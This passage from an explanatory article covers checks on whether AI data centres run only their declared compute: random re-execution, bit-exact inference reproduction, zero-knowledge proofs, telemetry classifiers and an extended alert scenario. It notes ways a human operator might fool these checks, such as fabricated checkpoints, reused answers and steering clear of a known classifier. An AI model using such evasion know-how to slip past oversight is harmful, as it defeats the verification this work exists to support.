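If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, regardless of the size of the data centre. In the hypothetical training run, 300 checks of 500 steps each would repeat 4% of the training. If only 0.1% of the records were false, the same chance would require 3,000 checks, which would repeat 40% of the training.

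An alert can greatly reduce the amount of checking. A flagged 30-second window normally falls between two checkpoints, so the checker can begin with the 500 steps between them, which are 0.013% of the run. Random checks are still needed to catch violations that never cause an alert.

Repeating the work exposes the model's weights and training data, so it has to happen on isolated computers that both sides can guard. A match also doesn't rule out other work on the same chips, and to detect that the checker still needs compute accounting. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator may be able to construct convincing checkpoints for training that never happened. One of the open research problems they list is how to test for code and data designed to fool the check.

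Rounding makes an exact comparison difficult. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so rerunning a truthfully declared job can produce slightly different numbers.

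*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that widely used inference software repeats its results exactly under the same conditions, as long as no result depends on which thread finishes first. Cankaya lists what the operator would have to record: the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs and the size of every batch. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is serving users. The checker doesn't need the same kind of GPU, because software can imitate the original GPU's rounding.

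The rounding errors then become useful evidence. If an operator adds undeclared requests to a batch, the last digits of the results may change, and a repeat with the declared batch size would not match. This could also close most of the 0.1-bit gap in the traffic records. However, the demonstration covers inference, and training is harder to repeat exactly because a single unrecorded difference would affect every later step up to the next checkpoint.

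Operators could use a zero-knowledge proof to show cryptographically that a computation took place without revealing its secret inputs. Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. At 40% of the A100's peak throughput, the pass itself would take less than half a second. Because the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long as the original work, this method is practical only for small samples.

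### The dispute over telemetry's role

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with evidence from people. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, and each could help explain an alert.

| Layer | Possible evidence about a flagged job |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed certificates of the code and data used |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchanged |
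| Analogue sensors and repeated computation | A comparison of the total work with the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know about the job |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts |
| National intelligence | Information the operator tried to keep secret |

The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. An engineer who was on duty at the time might explain an alert in minutes, though the explanation's reliability depends on the engineer.

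None of the six layers is a classifier that labels jobs from GPU readings, though the third uses power measurements, mainly to estimate the total work. Cankaya is more sceptical of coarse measures and expects that even a verified total of training operations, or a verified split between training and inference, would not be enough. Neither would show, for example, whether someone had used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, so Cankaya wants records that can identify every forward pass.

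Others would base an early-warning system mainly on classification. Cloud providers already collect many of the necessary readings, while traffic recorders and sealed facilities for treaty inspections have yet to be built. They argue that a result such as "possibly training" is enough to justify a closer look, even if it proves nothing. Rahman and Tajdari offer some support by describing the accuracy they report as a lower bound, since a checker with more information than nine basic readings should do better. A new disguise could still push accuracy below that bound.

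*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes power readings as a complementary source of evidence. Its detector learned only from training runs of Llama language models. It correctly placed training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, close to these examples, and placed inference and the training of an image-recognition network further away. Training runs of BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the detector's decision boundary.

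False alarms are the main weakness of an early-warning system. In the earlier example of 10,000 windows, 306 of the 316 alerts were false. A checker with enough staff to investigate only 30 alerts, chosen at random, would find about one of the ten hidden jobs. Cankaya points out that deterrence weakens if an operator can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, while an agreement would soon collapse if the checker treated every technical fault as a violation.

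Early warning also depends on records made before the alert. A checker cannot fingerprint traffic after it has passed or repeat training from a checkpoint that nobody saved, so the more expensive systems would have to run all the time anyway. Classification is a sensible starting point for a cloud provider, which can question its customers and keep its own logs. It is a weak basis for an agreement between rival states, because an operator who knows how the classifier works may be able to avoid alerts.

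### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a server with eight H100s is declared to serve a 70-billion-parameter model. One night between 1 and 5 a.m., a classifier labels nearly every window of telemetry as training. More detailed counters show the GPUs working at about 40% of their peak, which is typical of training but also of inference that mostly processes prompts. A classifier in Kimpson's tests mislabeled that kind of inference.

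The checker asks the operator, who says the server was classifying 325,000 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, with a one-word answer for each document. At 40% of peak, the server can process about 22,600 prompt tokens per second, so 325 million tokens would take four hours. The explanation fits, but a dishonest operator could have done the same calculation before answering.

The checker therefore picks 300 documents at random and requests the traffic records that contain them. Under Cankaya's plan, the operator delivers the data to three isolated sets of computers inside the data centre, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set compares the data with the stored hashes, repeats the inference and checks the answers. With GPUs as fast as the original ones, repeating the inference for 300 documents would take about 13 seconds. The computers release a result only if all three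 sets agree.

Cankaya distinguishes several ways this can go wrong. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check. If the repeated inference gives different answers, the operator may have run another job, but a wrong entry in the records or a technical fault could also cause this. If the three sets of computers disagree with one another, nothing leaves the facility and both sides investigate the equipment.

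If all 300 documents pass, the checker can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the 325,000 are genuine. The remaining 1% would take up about two and a half minutes of the server's time. The checker also has to look for repeated documents, because an operator could process one document, reuse its answer thousands of times and use the saved time for training. If there are few repeats, the checker can close the case as a false alarm and add the recording to the classifier's examples of inference.

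The traffic records might instead contain only 81 million tokens, which would explain one hour out of four. In the other three hours, the server could have trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 800 million tokens, enough to adapt an existing model. The operator might then admit that engineers had fine-tuned a model without declaring it, and hand over the checkpoints and data. The checker could repeat part of that training to confirm the account and decide whether the job was forbidden or merely undeclared.

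The operator might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal itself as a violation, and that inspectors could presume the operator is hiding a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The checker could then record a violation without learning what the server did during those three hours.
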